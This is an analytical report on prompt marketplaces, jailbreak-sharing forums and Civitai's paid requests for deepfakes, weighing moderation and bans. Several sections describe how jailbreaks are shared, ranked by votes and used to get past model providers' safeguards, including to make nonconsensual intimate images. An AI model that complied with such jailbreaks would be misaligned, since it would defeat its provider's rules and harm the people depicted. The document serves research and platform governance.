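# Prompt marketplaces and other third-party platforms as intermediaries in AI misuse

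## What prompt platforms are and where they stand between users and AI models

A prompt platform is a website that hosts, ranks or sells prompts (the text instructions people give an AI model) or things built mainly from them. The paid trade dates from 2022, when image generators such as DALL·E 2 and Midjourney were new, and most of it is for ordinary uses such as logo designs, product photographs and wallpaper patterns. But people who want a model to do what its maker forbids can often find a ready-made way to do it on a third-party site. The site's owner then stands between the person misusing the model and the model provider, which is the company (such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) that runs the model and sets its usage rules.

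### The things on offer

The simplest item on these platforms is a standalone prompt. The *Prompt Submission Guidelines* of PromptBase, the best-known paid shop, include a prompt that asks an image model for a tiny 3D icon in the style of a phone emoji, with a blank in square brackets for the buyer to fill in with a subject such as "koala". Image prompts tend to be short. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) collected 61,467 from a public gallery for *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*. These averaged 237 characters, of which 56 described the subject of the picture and the rest its style and finish.

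Developers also write system prompts, which are stored instructions that shape every conversation a product has with its users. A bakery, for example, might tell its assistant to discuss only cakes and opening hours. *PromptCOS* (2025) describes specialised markets for system prompts too, and reports that these prompts have leaked from products including Microsoft Bing.

A custom chatbot is a general model with a stored set of instructions, published for others to use. OpenAI calls its version a GPT, and one example in its *Introducing GPTs* explains the rules of board games. The builder can add reference files and connections to outside services. OpenAI is now phasing out GPTs. According to its *GPTs in ChatGPT*, holders of personal accounts can no longer create new ones, and the standard retirement date for Enterprise customers is 11 December 2026. Plugins, which can bundle instructions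 with connected apps, are to replace GPTs.

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads and follows. For example, a company might write a skill that tells the agent how to lay out the weekly sales report in the house format. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can apply an installed skill when it would help, without the user asking for it each time.

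A model add-on is a small file, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), that steers an image model towards a person, style or subject, such as watercolour landscapes. Unlike a prompt, it consists of numbers, so nobody can tell what it does by reading it.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its provider's rules forbid, even something trivial. If a provider barred its AI homework tutor from writing finished essays, a prompt written to get an essay from it anyway would be a jailbreak.

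### Who the intermediaries are

Seven kinds of business or community pass these things on. They differ in what they provide and, more importantly for misuse, in how much they can see of how it is used afterward.

| Kind | Examples | What the visitor gets | What the platform sees of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid prompt shop | PromptBase, PromptSea | The text of a prompt | Nothing after the sale, unless the buyer runs it on the site |
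| Free library | FlowGPT, AIPRM, prompts.chat | The text of a prompt | Usually nothing once someone copies the text |
| Forum | Reddit, Discord | Text in a post | Whatever users choose to post |
| Provider's own store | OpenAI's GPT Store | Use of a custom chatbot | The conversations, because the store's owner also runs the model |
| Model hub | Hugging Face, Civitai | A model or add-on file | Nothing after a download; the requests, if the hub runs the model |
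| Skill registry | ClawHub | Instructions, often with code | Usually nothing after a download |
| Access reseller | Sellers of stolen or unrestricted access | Use of someone else's model | Every request, if the reseller relays them itself |

The boundaries between types of platform are loose. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, compared eleven model hubs as of November 2023. Eight let visitors run models on the site as well as download them, and five gave developers some way to earn money. Nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than models' outputs and uses.

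Free platforms also have written rules. prompts.chat's *Terms of Service* place every contribution in the public domain and forbid prompts designed to generate harmful, illegal or abusive content. Hugging Face's August 2023 policy, which Gorwa and Veale reproduce, partly covered access resellers by banning proxies "primarily designed to bypass restrictions imposed by the original service provider".

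### One listing, from author to model provider

To sell the emoji icon prompt on PromptBase, its author uploads the text, a general description, the name of the model it suits and some sample images, as The Batch's *Prompting DALL·E for Fun and Profit* described the process in the site's early days. PromptBase now also asks for a test prompt, which is the template with its blank filled in. Staff run the test prompt on the model, compare the result with the samples and, if satisfied, publish the listing. Shoppers can browse the sample images but must pay to get the prompt's text.

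The buyer receives the template, four to nine examples, a guide and a licence. PromptBase explains to customers that they can copy the text into ChatGPT or Midjourney. The buyer fills in the template with "koala" or something else and sends the request to the model provider. The provider can see the completed prompt, the account that submitted it and the resulting image, but the marketplace can't see any of these.

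The provider lacks the information the shop has about a prompt, including the title that advertised its purpose, the author's identity, the reviews, and the number of copies sold. If forty people buy the same prompt, the provider sees forty accounts sending similar text. It could search its traffic for that text, but it would first have to know what to look for, and the shop has that information.

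If the prompt breaks the provider's rules, the buyer bears the risk, and the prompt's author has already been paid. The Decoder's *A new online marketplace sells prompts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3* noted at the shop's launch that such a prompt may fail or lead to a warning or suspension for the person using it.

Besides selling prompts, PromptBase gives each buyer 20 free credits to run the prompt on its own site, where it can see the request and the output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of where governments and companies can control models in use, treats the ability to see and act on each request, whatever the model provider does, as the decisive feature of platforms that route requests to models. A shop that starts running models therefore gains a power, and arguably a responsibility, that a shop selling only text does not have.

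Open models such as Stable Diffusion are the other exception, and they are worse for oversight. Anyone can download one and run it at home, where no provider sees the output either.

OpenAI does not let people who build custom chatbots, which it calls GPTs, read the conversations users have with them. OpenAI itself holds both the chatbots' stored instructions and the conversations, so it is far better placed than any outside marketplace to connect a listing with what people do with it.

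### Hosting, ranking and selling

A platform can do three jobs. Hosting means storing an item and delivering it to whoever asks for it. Ranking means deciding what visitors see first. Selling means taking payment, normally with the platform keeping a share. PromptBase does all three, but other platforms may do only one or two.

Its founder, Ben Stokes, described a problem with how the site ranked prompts in *New Prompt Problems* (2022), a post on his development blog, Tiny Projects. A new prompt got three or four hours in the "newest" row before later arrivals pushed it off the screen. After that, even a good prompt had almost no chance of being seen, because every category listed the most popular prompts of all time first. Stokes added a "trending" list that favoured recent prompts with many views and sales, then lists for the week and the month. These lists changed which prompts buyers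 came across without changing what the site hosted or charged. In the same post, he worried that popular prompts might be popular only because of where the site placed them.

According to G2, a software directory, PromptBase charges sellers nothing on sales through their own direct links and 20% on marketplace sales. The site stores and delivers the prompt in both cases, so the commission looks mostly like a charge for helping buyers find it.

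Other platforms do only some of the hosting, ranking and selling. A forum where members vote on jailbreaks, for example, hosts and ranks them but sells nothing. A site can also drop an item from its rankings while leaving it available to anyone with the address. A platform's contribution to a misuse may differ for each of these activities.

### What an ordinary shop earns

PromptBase opened in June 2022 with two prompts for sale. In *Introducing PromptBase, my next tiny project!* (Tiny Projects, 2022), Stokes compared it to an app store and set the revenue split at 80% for the author and 20% for the site. Early prices ranged from $1.99 to about $5.

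The only sales estimate with a stated method comes from Shen and colleagues, who studied prompt theft, the reconstruction of a prompt from the image it produced. To estimate how much business this theft would threaten, they added up the sales that PromptBase published for its top 50 authors. Those authors had sold approximately 45,000 prompts over nine months, for an estimated $186,525.

That works out as follows:

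- average price: $186,525 ÷ 45,000 = $4.145
- the platform's 20%: $37,305, or about $4,145 a month
- the authors' 80%: $149,220, or about $2,984 each over the nine months

The average falls within the range of prices at the time, but it may not be independent evidence. It is exactly $4.145, and the site disclosed sales, not earnings, so the researchers may well have multiplied a rounded count of sales by an assumed price. The total also leaves out every author below the top 50, though it is good enough to show that the scale is that of a small business.

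PromptBase still takes a 20% commission, which is 83 cents on a sale at that average price. The commission has to cover reviewing the listing, among other things, and the $1.66 from two sales hardly pays for a careful review.

In February 2026 the company added a subscription that splits revenue differently. Subscribers pay $14 a month on an annual plan, or $19 month by month, for ten downloads, and the prompt's author gets $1 for each download (PromptBase, 2026). If a subscriber uses all ten, the platform keeps $4 or $9 before costs, which is 29% or 47% of the payment. If the subscriber downloads nothing, it keeps the full payment. By default the plan includes prompts over 60 days old that cost $6.99 or less and have not sold for 60 days. The company therefore has a mild reason to keep old listings up, since prompts that had stopped selling now bring in some money.

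### What PromptBase checks before it lists a prompt

In July 2022, when PromptBase had 18 prompts, Stokes reviewed each submission himself, as he recounts in Tiny Projects' *Reviewing Prompts* (2022). The catalogue now has over 310,000 prompts, according to G2. PromptBase still promises that its team tests every prompt before it goes live. This is an example of pre-listing review, in which a platform checks an item before the public can find it.

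The guidelines list twenty reasons for declining a submission, seventeen of which concern quality, originality or proof that the author made the samples. Staff reject prompts that are too easy to guess, too narrow (3D doctor animals with moustaches, for instance) or too inconsistent in style. Software compares each new prompt with those already on sale to catch people relisting other authors' work.

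Three of PromptBase's reasons for rejecting prompts concern harm. It rejects "unsafe" prompts, which include chatbots that give medical advice as well as anything promoting illegal activity. It rejects prompts that circumvent the rules of the model's creator, which as written excludes every jailbreak. It also rejects sexual content, even if the model allows it. PromptBase says this last rule exists because payment processors such as Stripe restrict adult material. Although prompts are "just text", the company does not want to risk breaching those restrictions. It earns 83 cents a sale, so losing card payments would hurt it far more than losing any one prompt.

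The written rules are strict, but the review only checks whether the prompt does what its page promises. Staff run one filled-in example chosen by the author, so they learn little about what happens when a buyer puts other words in the brackets. They also don't follow the prompt after sale, though according to Tiny Projects' *Prompt Editing*, changes to a live listing's title, text or images trigger a "micro review".

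PromptBase acknowledges in its plagiarism rule that it cannot check the source of every prompt, so it reserves the right to remove some that it has already approved. The guidelines don't include figures on how many submissions it rejects for safety reasons, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban on circumventing model rules has much effect.

### Content and tools at once

Gorwa and Veale, writing about AI models, explain why this sort of moderation is hard. They begin with a case from 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, let it post there over 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no content policy that covered the model. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model up with more disclaimers and without the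 one-click features. The staff later blocked it altogether, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale argue that a moderator has to deal with the model both as a tool and as something full of hate speech. Models hold content because they memorise some of their training data. GPT-J, an open model, can be shown to have memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models can also reconstruct things they never stored word for word, such as an artist's style or a biography pieced together from scattered sources. A platform that hosts a model generally cannot inspect its training data, so it may learn of a problem only after the model is widely used.

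Because models are tools, platforms have to decide which uses should count when judging them, a question that mostly doesn't arise with posts. Gorwa and Veale distinguish the use the developer intended, the misuse that has actually happened, and the use that is possible or likely. They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to judge, since the model's title and description usually reveal it. Judging actual misuse requires monitoring the outside world, and judging possible or likely use requires foresight, both of which cost money.

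Judging content is much easier when the item is a prompt. Nothing is hidden in training data, so a moderator who opens the listing can read the whole item, and reading it is enough to catch an outright request for something forbidden. Records of text are also easy to keep. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes that public bodies keep their prompts in versioned repositories with licences, a record of origin and moderation logs. The only evidence for the proposal is a pilot, but nothing in it would be technically hard for a commercial marketplace.

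A prompt is a tool whose effects are hard to judge by reading it. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) reports interviews with 20 developers who build software around prompts, and who learned what a prompt did by running it and watching the model. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise lists questions about a prompt's content separately from questions about its behaviour. If people who write prompts for a living cannot rely on reading them, a marketplace's reviewers cannot either. PromptBase's own rules also acknowledge that different versions of a model can give significantly different results, so a test on this month's version is weak evidence about next month's.

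Prompts are easier to control than models in one respect, and Gorwa and Veale's argument needs adjusting for it. A prompt has no effect until someone runs it on a model. If a provider hosts that model, it can refuse the request, retrain the model or close the account, and the prompt stops being useful even if a thousand people have copied it. Nobody can similarly disable a model file stored on a thousand private computers. Prompt marketplaces are therefore a second line of control for prompts aimed at ChatGPT or Midjourney, but may be the only one for prompts aimed at open models.

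The original argument needs less adjustment for larger items. *SkillCODER* (2026) observes that skills are much longer than ordinary prompts and are divided into structured sections. Some also include code that runs on the user's machine, where a model provider's refusal may come too late or not at all. Checking a skill properly is more like reviewing software than moderating a post. Model add-ons are small model files, so the original argument applies to them in full.

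## Free sharing ranked by votes on FlowGPT, JailbreakChat and Reddit

Many jailbreaks have spread through places that, unlike PromptBase, have no commission to protect or payment processor to satisfy. People posted them without charge on Reddit, Discord and free prompt sites, where strangers tried them out and later visitors could use votes or comments to judge which ones were worth copying.

### Who shared jailbreaks in 2023

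The first systematic count, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. It uses prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Providers have since replaced the models of that period, so the study is now useful mainly as a historical record of who shared jailbreaks, and where, as the practice was becoming established.

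The researchers mostly let the platforms' users decide what counted as a jailbreak. On Discord and two of the Reddit forums, they looked for posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks or something similar, then checked the prompts by hand. On FlowGPT, a free site where users share and tag prompts, they took every prompt tagged "jailbreak". In AIPRM, a browser extension that adds ready-made prompts to ChatGPT, they searched each prompt and its description for the word. They included every prompt from JailbreakChat and the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak because both were dedicated to jailbreaks.

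Of the 15,140 prompts the researchers collected from 14 sources, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. That percentage is a poor measure of how common jailbreaks were among prompts in general, because the researchers had gone looking for them. In five of the sources, every prompt they kept was a jailbreak, and those five supplied 573 of the 1,405 jailbreaks.

As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the other prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 is complete agreement). This is good evidence that people can recognise a jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the users' tags were right, since kappa measures only how far the labellers agreed with each other.

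Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, for a total of about 250, or 18% of all the jailbreaks in the study. The busiest account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days. One person can hold several accounts, so the sharing may have been more concentrated than these figures suggest.

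Banning accounts would therefore have had a limited effect. Even if a moderator had identified and banned all 28 persistent accounts before they posted any jailbreaks, more than four-fifths of the jailbreaks would still have been posted. Banning the one-time posters afterwards would have prevented almost nothing, since they had already stopped.

The study is best known for finding that sharing moved from forums to websites, but its data show only that FlowGPT overtook the Reddit forums and Discord servers in the sample. Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit together supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in any month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. FlowGPT was by then the only website in the data, because the AIPRM data end in June 2023 and the JailbreakChat data in May. The shift may therefore not hold for prompt sites in general.

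Families of similar jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. A website that wanted to keep them out could have had about three weeks' notice by monitoring Reddit and Discord.

### FlowGPT and AIPRM compared

FlowGPT and AIPRM were the two large general collections in the study, and their figures look very different.

| | FlowGPT | AIPRM |
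|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected | 8,754 | 3,930 |
| Counted as jailbreaks | 405 (4.6%) | 25 (0.6%) |
| Accounts posting prompts | 3,505 | 2,777 |
| Accounts posting a jailbreak | 254 (7.2%) | 23 (0.8%) |
| What made it a jailbreak | The user's own tag | The word "jailbreak" in the title, description or prompt |
| Period | December 2022 to December 2023 | January to June 2023 |

FlowGPT's rate is about seven times AIPRM's, but I don't think the gap measures how much laxer its moderation was. A keyword search misses jailbreaks that don't use the word and picks up harmless prompts that do. Tags depend on what authors think will attract readers. The AIPRM data also cover a different period, which ends before the months when FlowGPT came to dominate the sample.

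FlowGPT's users also seem to have used the jailbreak tag loosely. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection to train software that detects jailbreaks, and found the labels inadequate for that purpose. They removed 1,036 items, all from FlowGPT, because these were long role-play stories meant to draw explicit content from poorly protected models and could not be reused for other requests. That number can't be subtracted from FlowGPT's 405, because Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 items marked as jailbreaks, over twice as many as the original study reports. A story that gets forbidden sexual content out of a model is arguably still a jailbreak, but FlowGPT's jailbreak collection probably isn't a set of all-purpose prompts for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

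FlowGPT's staff had better information than either research team. FlowGPT users labelled jailbreaks openly, and the upload form required them to say which model each prompt was for. About 90% of the jailbreaks were listed for GPT-3.5 and 3% for GPT-4. FlowGPT could therefore find prompts for breaking OpenAI's rules, sorted by target model, without detection software.

Shen and colleagues reported their concerns to FlowGPT and wrote that its security team was investigating. Their paper also says that only one of the five organisations they had contacted, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged their findings. They also saw users packaging a jailbreak with a model and offering the two as a service.

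FlowGPT's owner, Kaon AI, sells interactive stories through FlowGPT and a second product, Emochi, and raised $60 million at a valuation of several hundred million dollars, according to Variety's *AI Start-Up Kaon AI Raises $60 Million in Funding Round* (2026). GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* puts the company's recurring revenue at $45 million a year. Emochi, the main product, has more than two million daily users, who spend an average of 150 minutes a day on it.

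Kaon AI can afford careful review, unlike PromptBase, which makes 83 cents a sale, but its incentives are mixed. It sells long conversations with fictional characters, so it gains little from publicly hosting ChatGPT jailbreaks but may gain a good deal from permissive role-play. Many of the tagged items on FlowGPT were already role-play of this kind.

### How JailbreakChat's votes worked

JailbreakChat was a much smaller site, with 79 prompts in the 2023 study. Anyone could submit a jailbreak, which went on the list after a brief vetting. Logged-in visitors could vote a prompt up if it worked or down if it failed, and the site ranked prompts by up votes minus down votes.

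Suppose one prompt gets 120 votes for and 40 against, and another gets 60 for and 5 against. The first ranks higher by net votes (80 to 55), even though 92% of voters approved of the second and only 75% approved of the first. A prompt can gain net votes through exposure as well as success, and the prompts at the top get the most exposure. Ben Stokes had the same worry about PromptBase's list of popular prompts.

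Visitors could also change their votes. If a provider fixed the weakness behind a prompt, each supporter who came back and changed an upvote to a downvote would lower its score by two points. This could correct the ranking, but presumably most people who had got what they wanted never came back to vote again, so a popular prompt could stay near the top for some time after it had stopped working.

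The operator vetted the prompts and provided the voting buttons and sort order, but did not have to write any jailbreaks. Contributors supplied the text, and visitors tested it on ChatGPT, using their own accounts and at their own risk. They reported the results by voting, which gave the next visitor a better list. Without the sort order, a newcomer would have had to try 79 prompts of unknown quality one by one. The leaderboard also kept successful prompts in view, whereas on a busy forum newer posts soon push a good one down the page.

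Did people actually use the prompts at the top? Piet and colleagues could not check, because providers keep their traffic private, so they built a simple model from 188 dated records of the site's vote counts. It assumes two types of user. A novice picks prompt *i* with probability

P(i) = vᵢ ÷ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ)

where v is a prompt's net votes, m is the number of prompts listed, and any negative score counts as zero. An experienced user follows the same rule, but v is replaced by how fast the votes are rising.

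Suppose three prompts have 80, 15 and 5 net votes and are currently gaining 0, 2 and 6 votes a day. The novice picks the first prompt 80% of the time, while the experienced user never picks it and picks the third 75% of the time. The researchers drew ten prompts for each day, each equally likely to be chosen by either type of user. This is a sensible guess at how a leaderboard influences people's choices, but only the model providers have the data to test it.

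### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

The Reddit forum in the 2023 study outlived JailbreakChat. It had 13,500 members when the researchers counted. By the time Reddit banned it in December 2025, it had over 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site that covered the ban the same day. One user complained that the community had received no warning. Visitors found a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8.

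*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation into people who used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into fake bikini pictures. On Reddit, one user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another user replied with a fake image. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the image after WIRED told the company about them. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit intimate media made without the subject's consent and that the company had banned the forum where the exchange took place.

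The reports don't establish that the fake picture led to the forum's shutdown, and Reddit gave different reasons for the two actions. It removed the post under a rule that protects the woman in the photograph. Against the forum, it cited Rule 8 of its content policy, which protects Reddit itself by forbidding users to "break the site" or interfere with its normal use.

A jailbreak aimed at Gemini does not seem to break Reddit. Reddit later published clarifications of Rule 8, and the changes it highlighted concern unregistered bots, unauthorised scraping, copies of deleted posts and the mass creation of accounts. None mentions tricking another company's AI model. PiunikaWeb reports speculation that Reddit wanted to protect its data deals with AI companies, but offers no evidence for it. X's new terms, effective 15 January 2026, are clearer to users because they explicitly forbid jailbreaking.

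The ban was also unusual, unless Reddit classed r/ChatGPTJailbreak as spam or as unmoderated. In its transparency report for July to December 2025, Reddit attributes 76.7% of its community bans to spam and 98.4% of the rest to a lack of active moderation. All other reasons account for about one ban in 270.

The decision to remove the post was easy because it had an identifiable victim, broke a clear rule and contained nothing of value. Removing the forum also took down many posts that had harmed nobody. Shen and colleagues went through 1,602 posts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak in 2023 and extracted 225 jailbreaks, about one for every seven posts. Their method relied on a standard format and may have missed some, and the forum could have changed a lot in two years. Still, much of what people post on such forums is feedback, questions and news.

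But removing posts one at a time doesn't stop members from making requests, testing each other's prompts and voting, and moderators learn of an abusive image only after someone has made it. Deleting posts is not enough if a forum regularly produces abuse of this kind and its volunteer moderators won't stop it. Reddit may have had evidence that this was happening, but outsiders can't judge that from a notice that cites only "Rule 8".

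As an intermediate step, Reddit can also quarantine a forum, which puts a warning in front of it and keeps it out of recommendations. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that quarantines substantially reduced the number of new people joining the targeted forums but did little to change existing members' behaviour. That might be an acceptable tradeoff for jailbreaks, since so many of the people who shared them in 2023 were amateurs who took part only briefly.

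### Where the members went

There is little evidence of where the members went. PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but gave no source. The website-checking service URLert lists a self-hosted jailbreak forum whose web address dates from 20 December 2025. The timing suggests that the forum is a successor, but the listing does not prove that the same people run it. The forum gets little traffic and ranks about 1.8 millionth among the world's websites.

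Earlier bans give a better idea of what to expect from displacement, the movement of removed content or its users to another site. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, many members left the site and those who stayed used much less hate speech, according to research reviewed in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*. Two other communities moved to their own websites, where fewer people took part but some of the content became more extreme. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, follows users who rebuilt their banned forums on Voat, a site modelled on Reddit. Researchers could track them because many kept the same usernames.

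I think these findings apply only partly to jailbreaks. Hateful posts do much of their damage by reaching a large audience, so shrinking the audience helps in itself. A jailbreak forum could lose nine-tenths of its members and still produce a prompt that works, particularly if those who leave had posted only once. A ban probably does make the prompts harder for casual users to find. Someone with 36 jailbreaks to share will very likely look for a new forum, but people who were only curious may not bother.

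### The case for leaving forums open

Defenders of open forums say that providers and researchers can read them too. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) argue that online communities often discover weaknesses in AI models weeks or months before formal safety tests do. They built a system to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, collected 198 weaknesses between January and May 2025, and tested them on nine commercial models. However, the Reddit forums they name cover AI in general, so a project like theirs may not need a forum devoted to jailbreaks.

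The best example of a defence built from such sites is the jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained on material from JailbreakChat, FlowGPT, AIPRM, Reddit and Discord. They combined about 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated, to measure how a detector's accuracy changes over time. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining kept the miss rate to 0.3%, while only one ordinary request in a thousand was wrongly flagged.

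This supports the case for openness less than it seems to. After the first month, the detector learned from its own labels for new requests, with no further human labelling. A provider could do the same with its own traffic, which it has whether or not Reddit hosts a forum. Outside researchers do depend on public forums, because they have no such traffic.

The "new" requests in the experiment, however, also came from public sites. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks were repeated draws from 76 JailbreakChat prompts, and Shen and colleagues say that site stopped updating after May 2023. This may partly explain why jailbreaks seemed to change slowly. Piet and colleagues expect this kind of retraining to fail against a completely new type of attack, and they built a second detector to look for those. Early warning from a forum would be most useful against such attacks.

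In the 2023 study, one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites. People on Discord asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. If a ban pushes the most committed members into closed groups like these, fewer people will probably have each jailbreak, but outsiders will probably also take longer to learn that it exists.

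Openness helps defenders only if they act on what they see. An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 stopped most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested, but one effective prompt had been online for over 240 days. During that time, attackers could read it as easily as defenders. A private report, such as those companies reward through bug bounties, would have given OpenAI the same information without making it public.

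So the argument from visibility supports keeping a record of what these forums contain more strongly than it supports keeping them open to everyone. Reddit could have closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak to the public while giving model providers and vetted researchers access to its archive. To find out whether closing it reduced misuse, OpenAI and Google can compare the jailbreak attempts they saw before December 2025 with those afterwards.

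## Paid requests, payment companies and re-uploads on Civitai

Users of Civitai, a large site for sharing image models and the pictures made with them, can offer money for what they want, whereas the Reddit user who posted a photograph of a woman in a sari had to rely on a stranger to alter it for free. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and researchers have since traced where many of the removed files went.

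### How Civitai works

Civitai started in 2022. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. Users upload full image models and add-ons, and post pictures with the prompts that produced them. A visitor can download a model or pay Civitai to run it.

Payments on the site use an internal currency called Buzz, which Civitai sells at 1,000 units per dollar. Users spend it to generate images, tip each other and offer rewards. Creators can also turn the Buzz they earn into money through a compensation pool that Civitai announced. The company sets aside part of the previous month's revenue and divides it among qualified creators in proportion to the Buzz each hands in.

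To post a paid request, which Civitai calls a bounty, a user writes a title and description, usually adds sample pictures, offers an amount of Buzz and sets a deadline. Other users submit entries, and the requester chooses one or more winners. All of this is public, so Civitai can read what somebody wants before anyone has made it.

### What people asked for

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) is the main study of these requests. It covers 4,847 requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Requesters had picked a winner for 84% of them, and most of the rest had expired. About 62% of the requests were for an add-on and 30% were for finished images. The others included requests for videos, full models and training data.

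The researchers first sorted the requests by Civitai's own ratings of the sample pictures, which run from PG to XXX. They gave each request the rating of its most explicit picture and counted R or above as not safe for work. By this measure, 43% of requests were not safe for work, and 17% had at least one XXX picture. An R rating can mean partial nudity or graphic violence, so not all of the 43% is pornography. OpenAI's automated moderation tool agreed with Civitai's ratings on 77% of the requests that had pictures, and on 84% if R counted as safe, so Civitai's standard was stricter than OpenAI's.

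Checking only the images misses requests that show a mild picture but ask for explicit content in the text. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, against 150 requests that a person had labelled, then had it sort the remaining 2,752 requests by theme. This identified roughly 230 more requests as not safe for work, raising the share to 48%.

The weekly explicit share rose through the period and passed half by September 2024. Ghosh and colleagues leave open whether tastes, technology or users' responses to moderation drove the rise. Civitai's August 2024 ban on requests for depictions of real people may also have contributed a little, because most of those requests had mild sample pictures and having fewer of them would raise the explicit share. But excluding every such request from the data raises the overall share only from 48% to 51%, which is too small a change to explain a steady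 climb over more than a year.

The sums were small. Requesters paid an average of $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the others, for a total of about $27,300, or less than $1,800 a month. Some requesters also paid additional entrants privately, so the real total is higher. The top 50 authors on PromptBase sold several times as much in a shorter period.

### Requests for images of real people

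GPT-4.1 flagged 315 of the requests with mild pictures as requests for images of a real person, and a human reviewer rejected 16 of those flags. The model would not process very explicit images, so it was given only the titles and descriptions of requests already rated not safe for work. It flagged 31 of these, and the reviewer rejected seven. That left 323 confirmed requests, or 6.7% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed explicit requests that identified the person only in a picture.

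The rating describes only the sample pictures, so more than 24 of these requests may have posed a risk of sexual abuse. Someone who receives an add-on of an actress can run it at home and make whatever pictures they like, however she was dressed in the samples.

Of the 323 requests, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person, and two had multiple or unspecified subjects. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* also reported at least one early request for a private person with no significant public presence online.

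In four cases the requester claimed to be the subject or the subject's spouse. One said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had publicly questioned the request. His claim may have been true, but Civitai gave the woman no way to confirm it.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how far a few people dominated the requests, using the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone posts the same number and approaches 1 when one person in a large group posts everything. The formula is

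G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2n × total requests)

where xᵢ is the number of requests from person i, and n is the number of people. Suppose four people post one request each and a fifth posts six, making ten in all. The fifth person differs from each of the others by 5. There are four such pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 40. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 10 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.40.

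The actual figures were close to that, at 0.45 for requests for real people, 0.41 for safe-for-work requests and 0.37 for explicit ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56%, 53% and 49% of these requests, respectively. Requests for real people were therefore a little more concentrated than the rest, but banning that fifth would still have left 44% of the requests for real people.

As a safeguard, Civitai displayed a notice on some requests for a real person's likeness. The notice allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and gave the person or a legal representative a way to ask for removal. It appeared on 85.6% of the confirmed requests with mild content but only 58.3% of the explicit ones, leaving ten of the 24 explicit requests unmarked. Those ten most clearly broke the rules, and Civitai had already rated the pictures on most or all of them as explicit.

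Even a notice on every page would have done little to help most subjects, because they have to know about a request before they can ask Civitai to remove it. The August 2024 ban should have made the notice unnecessary, but Ghosh and colleagues found that requests for real people continued after it and that old ones were still on the site when they wrote.

### What a price adds

A site that only hosts files depends on what people choose to make and upload. People make add-ons of film stars without being asked, because they are fans or because many others will download the result. Hardly anyone would make one of a stranger's former classmate without being asked. A paid request lets the person who wants that add-on advertise a payment for it to thousands of people who know how to make it.

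A reward of six dollars may be enough for someone who already has the equipment. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some makers of add-ons had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and that a tutorial advertised the process as taking 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Several people may compete for the reward, and the winning add-on can produce any number of pictures for anyone with a copy.

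Paid requests account for very little of the supply, however. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai whose makers had tagged them as depicting a celebrity, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Even if each of the 323 requests had produced an add-on, those add-ons would equal less than 1% of the number of celebrity models. The celebrity models had received a total of about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents each. Tips are very unlikely to have motivated most of their makers, though some may have earned money in other ways.

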